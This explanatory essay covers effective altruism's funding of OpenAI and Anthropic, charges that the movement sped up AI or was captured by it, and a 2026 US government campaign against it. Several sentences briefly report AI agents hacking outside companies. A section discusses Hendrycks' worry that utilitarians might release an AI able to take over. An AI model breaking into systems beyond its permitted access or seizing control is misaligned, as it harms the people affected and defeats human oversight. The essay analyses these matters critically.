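Effective altruists and rationalists have funded two of the companies building the AI they fear. The movement's largest donors gave OpenAI $30 million while it was a nonprofit, and some of its richest supporters were early investors in Anthropic. Critics accuse the movement of speeding up AI, of being too close to Anthropic to oppose it, and of buying influence over AI policy in Washington.

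The charges of acceleration and capture matter most if advanced AI is dangerous, which many of the movement's other critics deny. A reader therefore can't simply add all the criticisms together. For example, someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible has no reason to object that the movement may have hastened it.

### The OpenAI grant

Most of the movement's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give mainly through Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal rights, AI safety and effective altruism itself, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

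Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) sets out the terms of the best-known grant, a recommended $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, acknowledged in a notice that most of the work at OpenAI, then less than two years old, was on "advancing the state of the art in technical AI research". The donors knew they were paying for more capable AI, and hoped to gain a say in how OpenAI handled it.

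Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* recommended giving Yudkowsky's institute (MIRI) $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI received. The funder had doubts about MIRI's approach and found the quality of its technical work hard to judge.

Some rationalists objected at the time. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), a blog post that also appeared on LessWrong, calculated that the OpenAI grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. It argued that OpenAI also gained the public support of a leading safety funder, which was more useful to it than the money.

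It is hard to tell what the board seat achieved. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the effective altruists' forum, one participant recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman offered the seat as a casual invitation, not as something for sale, and adds that it is hard to show what any board member changed. Karnofsky stepped down in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked for him, took his place. In the most dramatic attempt to use the board's power, she and three other directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days and Toner left the board.

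Spending on AI safety has grown greatly since then. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety research, security and training people for the field. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a post on the forum, reports that Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total.

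| Year | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| By 2022 | FTX | Anthropic | $500 million, as an investment |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | RAND, a think tank | $10.5 million |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving | AI safety research, security and training | $168 million |
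| 2026 | Anthropic | Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards | $40 million |

### FTX and its collapse

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were among the first investors. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, made the largest early investment, $500 million.

Bankman-Fried was then the second-largest donor to effective altruism. He had secretly let his trading firm, Alameda Research, spend FTX customers' deposits on investments, political donations and property. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in early November 2022, billions of dollars were missing, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the FTX bankruptcy estate's stake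 in Anthropic at roughly 8% and says it sold for a reported $884 million in 2024.

Critics concluded that the movement's ethics had helped to produce the fraud. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) begins the story with a lunch in 2012, at which MacAskill persuaded Bankman-Fried to "earn to give" by taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. Torres argues that this advice taught Bankman-Fried to judge his conduct only by its consequences. Torres also accuses MacAskill and others of promoting a false image of Bankman-Fried as living modestly, when he flew on private jets and lived in a $35 million penthouse.

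Bankman-Fried's statements give this argument some support. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said, with some qualifications, that he would take the bet repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, but after ten rounds the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840. Someone willing to risk the world on these terms may well take similar risks with other people's savings.

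MacAskill answered that he had always warned people not to break ordinary moral rules for the greater good, citing passages he had published before the collapse. Those passages show that fraud was against the movement's stated principles, but not that its leaders were careful about whose money they took. Semafor reported a week after the bankruptcy that effective altruists had debated Bankman-Fried's ethics as early as 2018.

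Many members lost confidence in one another. Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics at the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, describes a "crisis of faith", after which effective altruists stopped publicly claiming to be more trustworthy than other people. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

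### Did the movement speed up AI?

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the charge that the movement sped up AI development. It describes the movement's links to the leading AI companies. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and met one of DeepMind's founders at one of the institute's events. Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference in 2015 and helped found OpenAI a few months later. Anthropic's founders said they left OpenAI because of their ideas about alignment.

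Landau-Taylor also describes how the movement supplied AI companies with staff. From 2015 to 2022, its leaders invited the companies to speak and recruit at effective altruism conferences. Money for training may have a similar effect today. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, one research programme admits 4% to 7% of applicants, and over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Some jobs in that field are at companies that build leading models, so money meant for safety can end up training those companies' staff.

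Sam Altman has said much the same about Yudkowsky. In February 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had some reason to tease Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut OpenAI down, but he was also well placed to know why it was started.

This is good evidence that the movement influenced who founded these companies and their stated aims, but much weaker evidence that it affected how fast AI progressed. In 2012, three years before the conference, Sutskever had helped build the image-recognition system that set off the boom in deep learning. Researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and Google had strong commercial reasons to develop it. OpenAI already existed when Open Philanthropy made its grant, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company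 two years later.

Defenders reply that others would have built these systems anyway. That is probably true, but the critics' charge is that the movement helped them arrive sooner. If it brought powerful AI forward by two years, people had two years less to prepare. The extra time would have helped less than it might seem, because researchers would have had only weaker systems to study, but it would have helped somewhat. Nobody has produced a convincing estimate of how much time was lost, and it could be close to zero.

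The reply can also be used too freely. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, David Krueger told Canadian legislators that AI developers reason, "If we don't do it, somebody else will." He thinks they're wrong to treat the race as unstoppable, because governments could limit access to the huge numbers of chips it depends on. Each company that joins also gives the others more reason to hurry, so companies that join because they expect a race can help cause one.

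Landau-Taylor says the movement was warned. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI, whether publicity about dangerous AI might inspire people to build it. He recalls that both thought this entirely plausible and that neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm. His memory of two conversations is weak evidence, but Vinge had written twenty years earlier that competition would push people to build superintelligence, so the risk was not hard to foresee.

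He expects campaigners to make the same mistake with governments. He argues that if they convince the United States that AI is powerful enough to decide the future, the government will fund it for military use rather than regulate it to a halt. The Trump administration has since pushed for faster AI development, but it did so while calling the fear of AI a hoax, so its policy doesn't test his prediction.

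Landau-Taylor does not share the fear and sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. He accepts the movement's premises only to argue that its strategy fails on its own terms. Gebru (2022) makes a related charge without accepting those premises, writing in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* that the movement is "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems". The harms she means include bias and exploitation, so her charge would matter even if no machine ever threatened humanity.

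### Is the movement too close to Anthropic?

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The next day, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should take the lead instead. Torres had made a similar complaint in September, calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicting that the sale would bring the movement billions of dollars.

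*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) lists what Anthropic, its staff and its founders have promised to give away. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit. About half its staff take part in a donation programme, in which the company gives up to three shares for each one an employee pledges. TechCrunch valued these commitments at $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. The seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the sale price, but the company describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

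No one knows how much will go to effective altruist causes. The founders have not decided who will receive their money. The company's first gifts from a $50 million programme went to groups such as a food bank and a winter shelter. Staff who care about malaria or farmed animals may give billions to those causes and nothing to AI safety.

Still, the money creates a conflict of interest, even if everyone involved is honest. Anthropic's share price fell between Thursday and Monday of the first week or so of trading, which reduced TechCrunch's $156 billion figure to $144 billion. That $12 billion drop is about one and a half times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. A law that slowed AI down could cause a far larger loss. Charities that hope for a share of this wealth would therefore lose money if governments adopted the policies that many people in AI safety want. They would also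 be relying on one company's shares, four years after the collapse of FTX.

Moskovitz has tried to reduce this conflict. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reproduces part of a New York Times article on his investment. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from it. He says they invested "to promote safety, not racing", and wants Anthropic and its rivals to slow down. But his spokesman would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check what it does with the shares.

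### Who controls Anthropic, and who criticises it

Landau-Taylor writes that the household of Karnofsky and his wife, Daniela Amodei, has overseen billions in donations and also controls Anthropic. The claim about control is exaggerated. According to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the seven founders together hold 50.1% of shareholders' votes, split nearly equally among them. Amazon and Google own more of the company, with stakes worth about $316 billion, compared with the founders' $142 billion.

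In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) notes that Time found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, but that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, two of its founders, has identified as an effective altruist. Torres counts Dario among the very first. The ties are real, and they matter more than whether the Amodeis accept the label. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, as does Joe Carlsmith, who spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy studying whether AI would be dangerous.

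Some critics go beyond the evidence. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant* (Shultz, 2026) describes the company's newly rich employees as effective altruists, or "hiding in plain sight", or at least curious about the movement. Nobody could show that they don't belong to a group defined this broadly.

People who take these jobs usually say that safety work needs access to the best models and to the people who decide how to train them. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help write the document describing how Anthropic's AI should behave, a job that hardly exists outside such companies. He discloses in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, though he says he speaks only for himself. This was courteous and open, but it also shows how employment can make a person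 more careful about what they say.

Other members are blunter. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, MIRI's Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), attacks the excuse that the company can't stop the race but can run it more safely than its rivals. He does not claim to know whether joining was wrong, but he thinks anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence must do "everything in your power" to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to build it. He thinks Anthropic's leaders have not done so.

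Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company's filing for investors plays down the danger and makes AI that improves itself the core of the business plan. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, published in Transformer, accuses Anthropic of watering down bills to regulate AI, although Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.

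These examples show that the movement can criticise Anthropic, but money and friendship may still make its criticism rarer and milder. Soares works for an organisation that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, so his willingness to criticise Anthropic is weak evidence that a young researcher who hopes to work there next year would do the same.

Anthropic answers that its presence makes AI safer. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei on the day of the listing, saying that an "obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start, but its new shareholders may care less about safety.

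### Would some utilitarians accept replacement by AI?

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, fears that some people guiding AI would not fight hard enough for humanity. His argument in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) starts from total utilitarianism, which counts all wellbeing equally, whoever has it. If AI systems can feel, and can turn electricity into happiness more efficiently than people, this view favours giving the resources to them. Philosophers call such a being a utility monster.

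Hendrycks points to a paper in which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a compromise that would give such AI systems 99.99% of resources and people the other 0.01%. He grants that perhaps nobody at an AI company would choose human extinction, but he worries about what utilitarians might do if the public voted to keep people in charge of AI permanently. If they thought this would waste most of the universe's potential happiness, they might release a system that could take over, and accept some risk that it would kill everyone.

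Hendrycks cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that roughly one AI professional in ten would accept the end of humanity because AI would be morally better, and one in twenty because it would be fitter to survive. These are Critch's impressions, and Hendrycks offers no survey to support them. He also lists marriages and shared houses that connect Anthropic's leaders with effective altruism, but we can't infer the leaders' views on utility monsters from these ties.

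The compromise in Shulman and Bostrom's paper also counts against Hendrycks's argument. A utilitarian who accepted it would give up only one ten-thousandth of the possible wellbeing, so a strict utilitarian should agree to it if leaving people their share made a peaceful outcome more likely by more than one part in 10,000. Hendrycks has a fair answer, which is that people might refuse to give up control on any terms, in which case no such compromise would be possible.

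He proposes an alternative called "Eigenism", which says that each of us should weigh others' wellbeing by how closely we are connected to them. This protects humanity from replacement, but it seems to permit much ordinary prejudice, since people often feel more connected to their own nation or race. A person can reject replacement by AI without adopting Eigenism, for example by holding that people have a right not to be killed.

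Hendrycks has himself advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, though TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* reports that he holds no equity and takes a salary of $1 a year. Center for AI Safety's *AISN 51 AI Frontiers* announced that his organisation had also founded AI Frontiers, which published both his essay and Williams's. Two of the harshest recent attacks on effective altruism's closeness to the industry therefore appeared in a publication whose founders started it because they fear advanced AI.

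### Paid advisers in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a network of AI advisers in Washington. Through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, it helped pay for fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that such advisers drew attention from existing harms to distant catastrophes, and that the licensing rules some of them favoured would protect leading companies from competition.

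Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) said the story had received too little attention, and stressed that many of those involved had links to several organisations at once. Jason Matheny, for example, had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and was running RAND when Open Philanthropy gave it $10.5 million to spend at his discretion on AI governance work. Landau-Taylor notes that he was also briefly a trustee of the body that helps govern Anthropic, and resigned to avoid a conflict of interest.

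A fellow in a senator's office can draft questions, choose which experts to invite and explain a bill to people who have no time to read it. This gives fellows real influence, and voters rarely know who pays for them. Outside groups commonly fund such fellows, however. Scientific societies have placed fellows in Congress since the 1970s, and two months after its first story, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also helping to fund AI fellows there. To show that Horizon's fellows changed policy, someone would have to compare what their offices did with what similar offices did without Horizon fellows.

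Defenders add that the industry spends far more on politics. In August 2025, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to strict regulation, with more than $100 million. By Landau-Taylor's count, Open Philanthropy directed about $15 million in 2024 to small organisations that give AI policy activists a career. Totals are hard to compare because lobbying records leave out fellowships and think tanks.

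Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action falls on both sides of this comparison, because it came from an AI company but advances the movement's aims by supporting AI safeguards. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, includes groups linked to effective altruism in what he calls a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that would hold American AI back. Landau-Taylor thinks similar people have pushed AI forward. Both could be partly right if the movement sped up AI in the 2010s and has since begun to slow it down.

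### What a funding link shows about motive

A grant record shows who paid whom, when, and how much. It can also reveal a conflict of interest, which is a reason to check someone's claims more carefully. But it does not show why recipients believe what they say, because they may have adopted the funder's views to get the grant, or the funder may have chosen people who already held those views.

Dates sometimes help to tell these apart. Yudkowsky was warning about unfriendly AI in the early 2000s, more than a decade before Open Philanthropy made its first grants and long before anyone could get rich from language models. Money cannot explain why he first believed AI was dangerous, though it may explain why thousands of others heard the idea and why some of them could make a career of it.

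Some critics also infer motives from the warnings themselves, saying that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful. Shultz found "apocalyptic warnings" in Anthropic's filing, while Mowshowitz thought it barely mentioned the danger. Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so even many warnings would be weak evidence of sincerity or salesmanship.

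Conduct that costs someone money is better evidence. Moskovitz gave up a personal profit of billions of dollars, which is hard to explain if he invested in Anthropic to get richer. The founders' pledges will be similar evidence only if the founders keep them. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. If the groups they then support keep calling for limits on Anthropic as often as groups that receive nothing from its staff, the charge of capture will look much weaker.

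## The political record: the US government's campaign against effective altruism in 2026

In September 2026, a resignation at Anthropic set off a campaign by senior US officials against effective altruism. They claimed that activists had staged the alarm about AI, that an un-American ideology lay behind it, that caution would let China win, and that the danger did not exist. Any one of these claims could be true even if the others were false.

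### From a resignation to a "hoax"

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and said he was leaving the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, on X of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was too weak for the pressure the companies were under, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

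Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time people who still worked at the companies agreed publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, collects other reactions. Two more Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution". On 13 September, Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

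Coxon and Amodei disagreed about what to do. Coxon had written that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In an essay published the day before his CNN interview, Amodei called for a slower pace but said this did not mean halting training. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for slower development, after several incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside companies.

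David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's "AI czar" for a year and still advises him, co-hosts the technology podcast *All-In*. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the podcast on 11 September, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop". On Monday 14 September, Trump wrote a series of posts calling the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" to sabotage America and his legacy. He then telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at the podcast's conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax.

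On the same day, the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X from the account of its chief technology officer, Emil Michael. According to Scribner, Michael told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) treats the post as part of a wider online effort that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

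Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's attack is often quoted alongside these, but he made it in February, during a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him condemning "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission". People can support or oppose those limits whatever they think about superintelligence.

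### Andreessen's manifesto

All four of the officials' arguments had appeared in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay the investor Marc Andreessen published in June 2023. He wrote that some of those who warned about AI were paid to do so and that others belonged to a cult. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill people a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code and does not want anything. He thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI.

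He followed this in October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists "existential risk" among enemy ideas. It says that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder. Effective altruists also count the deaths that a decision would cause or prevent, but Andreessen counts only the deaths that delay would cause. Someone who thinks AI has even a small chance of killing everyone would also have to count the lives that delay might save. His case for speed therefore depends on his claim that this danger is not real.

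Andreessen now sits on the president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs. Its other members include Mark Zuckerberg and another *All-In* host, David Friedberg (Basu, 2026, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*).

### Did activists stage the alarm?

Sacks has done the most to spread the charge about motive. He calls the groups that campaign for AI safety a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and by November 2025 he was arguing that they had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. As evidence, he cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of technology (Fortune, 2025). Weiss-Blatt documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium, and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

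The campaigns' funding is real, but a map of donors doesn't show why the public distrusts AI. People also hear about AI from their employers, their children's schools and the news. To support his claim, Sacks would need evidence that people who encountered the campaigns became more distrustful than similar people who did not.

After Coxon resigned, his critics looked for signs that he had help. A week later, Ben Goertzel, who is himself trying to build AGI, described Coxon in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) as a "long-time AGI doomer" who went to work for the big AI companies and then chose his moment with an activist network behind him. Other sceptics noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. Three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes.

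This is fairly good evidence that Coxon planned his announcement and that some people knew about it in advance, but poor evidence that he was lying. As paddo points out, newspapers routinely agree to hold stories until a set time, and several chief executives had coordinated their own calls for a slower pace. Coxon also left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, an expensive choice if he did not mean what he said. Goertzel himself thinks the fear "seems heartfelt".

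Coxon's history matters because many readers took him for a programmer who became frightened by what he saw at work. If he already feared AI before OpenAI hired him, his resignation is weaker evidence of what happens inside these companies. He also joined Anthropic only in July, so he spent at most about ten weeks there. The replies from current staff are stronger evidence, although Hubinger was not an outsider either, since he had worked at Yudkowsky's institute before joining Anthropic. Pachocki has no such background, but he called only for caution and gave no probability of extinction.

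Zvi Mowshowitz, the rationalist newsletter writer, offered another explanation for the flood of replies: a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves reveal it once they see others doing so. From the outside, this can look just like a coordinated campaign, because many people suddenly say the same thing. The timing of the posts therefore cannot show which one happened, though private messages could.

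Trump asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. The simplest answer is that they believe the danger is real. The *All-In* hosts more cynically connected the alarm with the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. Companies that sell access to their models might well welcome rules that hurt free competitors. That could explain support for expensive licences, but not for Coxon's temporary ban, which would hurt the leading companies most.

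The administration's allies have also paid to influence public opinion. Sacks endorsed an operation of more than $100 million to advance Trump's AI agenda in the midterm elections and punish candidates who favoured tougher regulation. On 16 November the Midas Project, a watchdog group, ran an investigation in its online publication, Model Republic. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to share largely pro-industry articles, some attacking "AI doomers". It identified at least two dozen AI campaigns, and only three of the articles they promoted took a cautious view of AI.

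The investigation inferred the payments from tracking links that it connected to a marketing company called Urban Legend, which declined to comment. One post was labeled as an advertisement and named a group connected to Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Other campaigns had ties to a group associated with Sacks. This evidence does not show that Americans who like AI have been fooled, for the same reason that Weiss-Blatt's map does not show that those who fear AI have been.

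### An ideology that puts foreigners and shrimp first?

A political adviser outside the White House wrote the most detailed version of the charge about ideology, in a memo that was circulating in the White House in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the memo for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser also lists abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, and names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network.

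The memo is right that effective altruists send money abroad, that some of them worry about shrimp, and that longtermists care a great deal about people who do not yet exist. But the word "over" misstates the principle of impartiality. An effective altruist who pays for bed nets in Malawi rather than a school in Ohio usually thinks the same money saves more lives there, not that Malawians matter more. Someone who believes that a country owes more to its own citizens can reasonably reject impartiality, and many people do.

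The memo's account of Anthropic is weaker. Curi and Caputo note that it does not directly tie the most inflammatory items on its list to Amodei. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism", and Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the document that guides the company's AI, said it was "not a theme of the organization". Both statements understate the movement's ties to the company's founders and early funders, but they still make the Amodeis poor examples of people who put the movement's doctrines before their country.

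Some of the hostility seems to be cultural. When Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, White House officials advised against it because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird". In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 70% placed themselves on the left, which makes them easy for a Republican administration to attack. But Curi and Caputo also quote a Democratic donor and entrepreneur with money in an AI company who called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous.

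None of this bears much on the risk of extinction. Scott Alexander's arithmetic showed that the fear of AI does not depend on caring about future generations. It does not depend on caring about foreigners either, since Americans would die along with everyone else. In May 2026 more than 60 figures loyal to Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a campaign called Humans First, asking him to examine and approve the most powerful new models before their release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a part in the campaign's origins, which led some of Trump's allies to suspect that wealthy interests were secretly behind it. Even if that were true, signing the letter did not make Bannon and the others effective altruists.

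### Would caution let China win?

The argument about China is the most serious of the four, because it could be a good reason to go fast even if AI is dangerous. Sacks built Trump's original AI policy on the idea that China was a greater threat than a catastrophe caused by AI. That policy came into question in May 2026, when the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough for officials to consider reviewing the most advanced models before release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that the proposed 90-day review was too long for a field that moves so fast and could let China catch up, and Trump weakened the plan.

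They were right that a delay has drawbacks, but a three-month review need not set the US back three months in the race. While officials test a model, the company can use it in its own research and train the next one. The company mainly loses three months of sales, and the country loses three months' use of the model. A ban on training, such as the one Coxon suggested, would reduce the American lead much more unless China accepted it too. People who want a pause therefore usually want an international agreement, but Trump quickly rejected the idea of an international slowdown.

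The argument also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the United States gains nothing by building one first. Officials who cite the race with China must still show that the danger is small, or that American companies would handle it better than Chinese ones.

The administration's own policy makes it harder to accept the argument that a few months of safety testing would give China too great an advantage. The administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, which needs advanced chips to compete. Supporters say the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. They may be right, but the sales also give China the means to build AI.

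### Is the danger a hoax?

Trump gave no evidence about AI when he called its danger a hoax. He compared it to other things he has called hoaxes, including climate change, the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia, and his impeachments. He also implied that AI needs some safeguards when he wrote that the only "guardrails" it needed were a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

He could have found better arguments. David Thorstad denies that the usual reasoning shows AI would try to disempower humanity, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow adoption to limit its effects. Those arguments are about how likely a disaster is. Calling the warnings a "hoax" also implies that the people giving them know they are false. Hubinger would then have to be lying when he says he earnestly believes AI could kill everyone, a statement that embarrassed his employer two months before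 it sold shares to the public. His number is a personal estimate and may be badly wrong, but there is no sign that he made it up.

The government's own behaviour doesn't fit the claim well either. In May it was worried enough about the dangers of one model to consider new controls. In October the State Department sent an internal cable telling staff to call AI "super intelligence" in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, following Trump's change of name, according to *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). Diplomats must now describe existing software with the term Bostrom and Yudkowsky use for the AI they fear.

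### Critics on the left

Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, published his essay on 17 September, three days after Trump's posts. He thinks the movements' popular ideas are absurd, but he finds effective altruism's basic advice, to base charity on evidence rather than sentiment, almost impossible to disagree with. He objects mainly to combining that advice with a fixation on extinction in the very distant future.

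Marshall admits that he lacks the knowledge to judge the dangers of AI. He had read that Coxon spent his formative years in London's rationalist scene, and he writes that the number of "AI doomers" from that world gives him "a lot of pause". He still refuses to conclude that AI is safe, which is sensible for an outsider, since the strangeness of the people giving the warnings is not evidence that they are wrong.

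But his criticism works better against longtermism than against Coxon and Hubinger. Talking Points Memo describes people who worry about what may happen in centuries, millennia or even millions of years, while Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years.

Other writers on the left accuse effective altruists of serving the technology industry's owners, whereas the Trump administration accuses them of holding the industry back. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), published in *The Nation*, argues that the movement's excesses are far worse than the doomerism Trump complained about. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the *New Republic*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth and the oligarchy they wanted to build.

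### What has happened since

By 23 September, Forlini thought hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, though news of AI agents breaking into companies could explain that just as well as anything officials said. After reading Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders had promised a bill to pause AI development, and he introduced one in September with Representative Greg Casar. The bill has not become law. Anthropic's sale of shares broke records in November, though investors had worried that Trump's hostility would hurt it.

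Trump has meanwhile stayed close to the industry's supporters. On the weekend of 19 September he announced a new post, AI czar, and Chamath Palihapitiya, another *All-In* host, was soon mentioned as a candidate. A White House spokesman said that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his openness to technology leaders had widened America's lead.

People inside the AI companies told Axios they feared that warnings about AI would come to sound like opposition to Trump. Voters might then decide whether AI is dangerous based on the party they support. Bannon's letter suggests that this had not happened by May, and Curi and Caputo still described AI safety as a bipartisan concern at the end of September.

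## Surveys and experiments: who shares the fear and does it distract from present harms?

Effective altruists are certainly unrepresentative, but by September 2026 most Americans shared some version of their fear of AI. The memo that circulated in the White House treated that fear as the creed of a strange and unrepresentative movement. Critics such as Timnit Gebru instead complain that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from the harm AI already does. Researchers have tested part of that complaint in experiments.

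### The movement's survey of itself

Effective altruists have surveyed themselves since 2014, and 2,078 people took part in the 2024 round. According to Forlini, their average age was 32, 68.8% were men, 75% were white, and 70% leaned left. Only 4.5% placed themselves on the right. A quarter were vegan, and almost 80% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the top 200.

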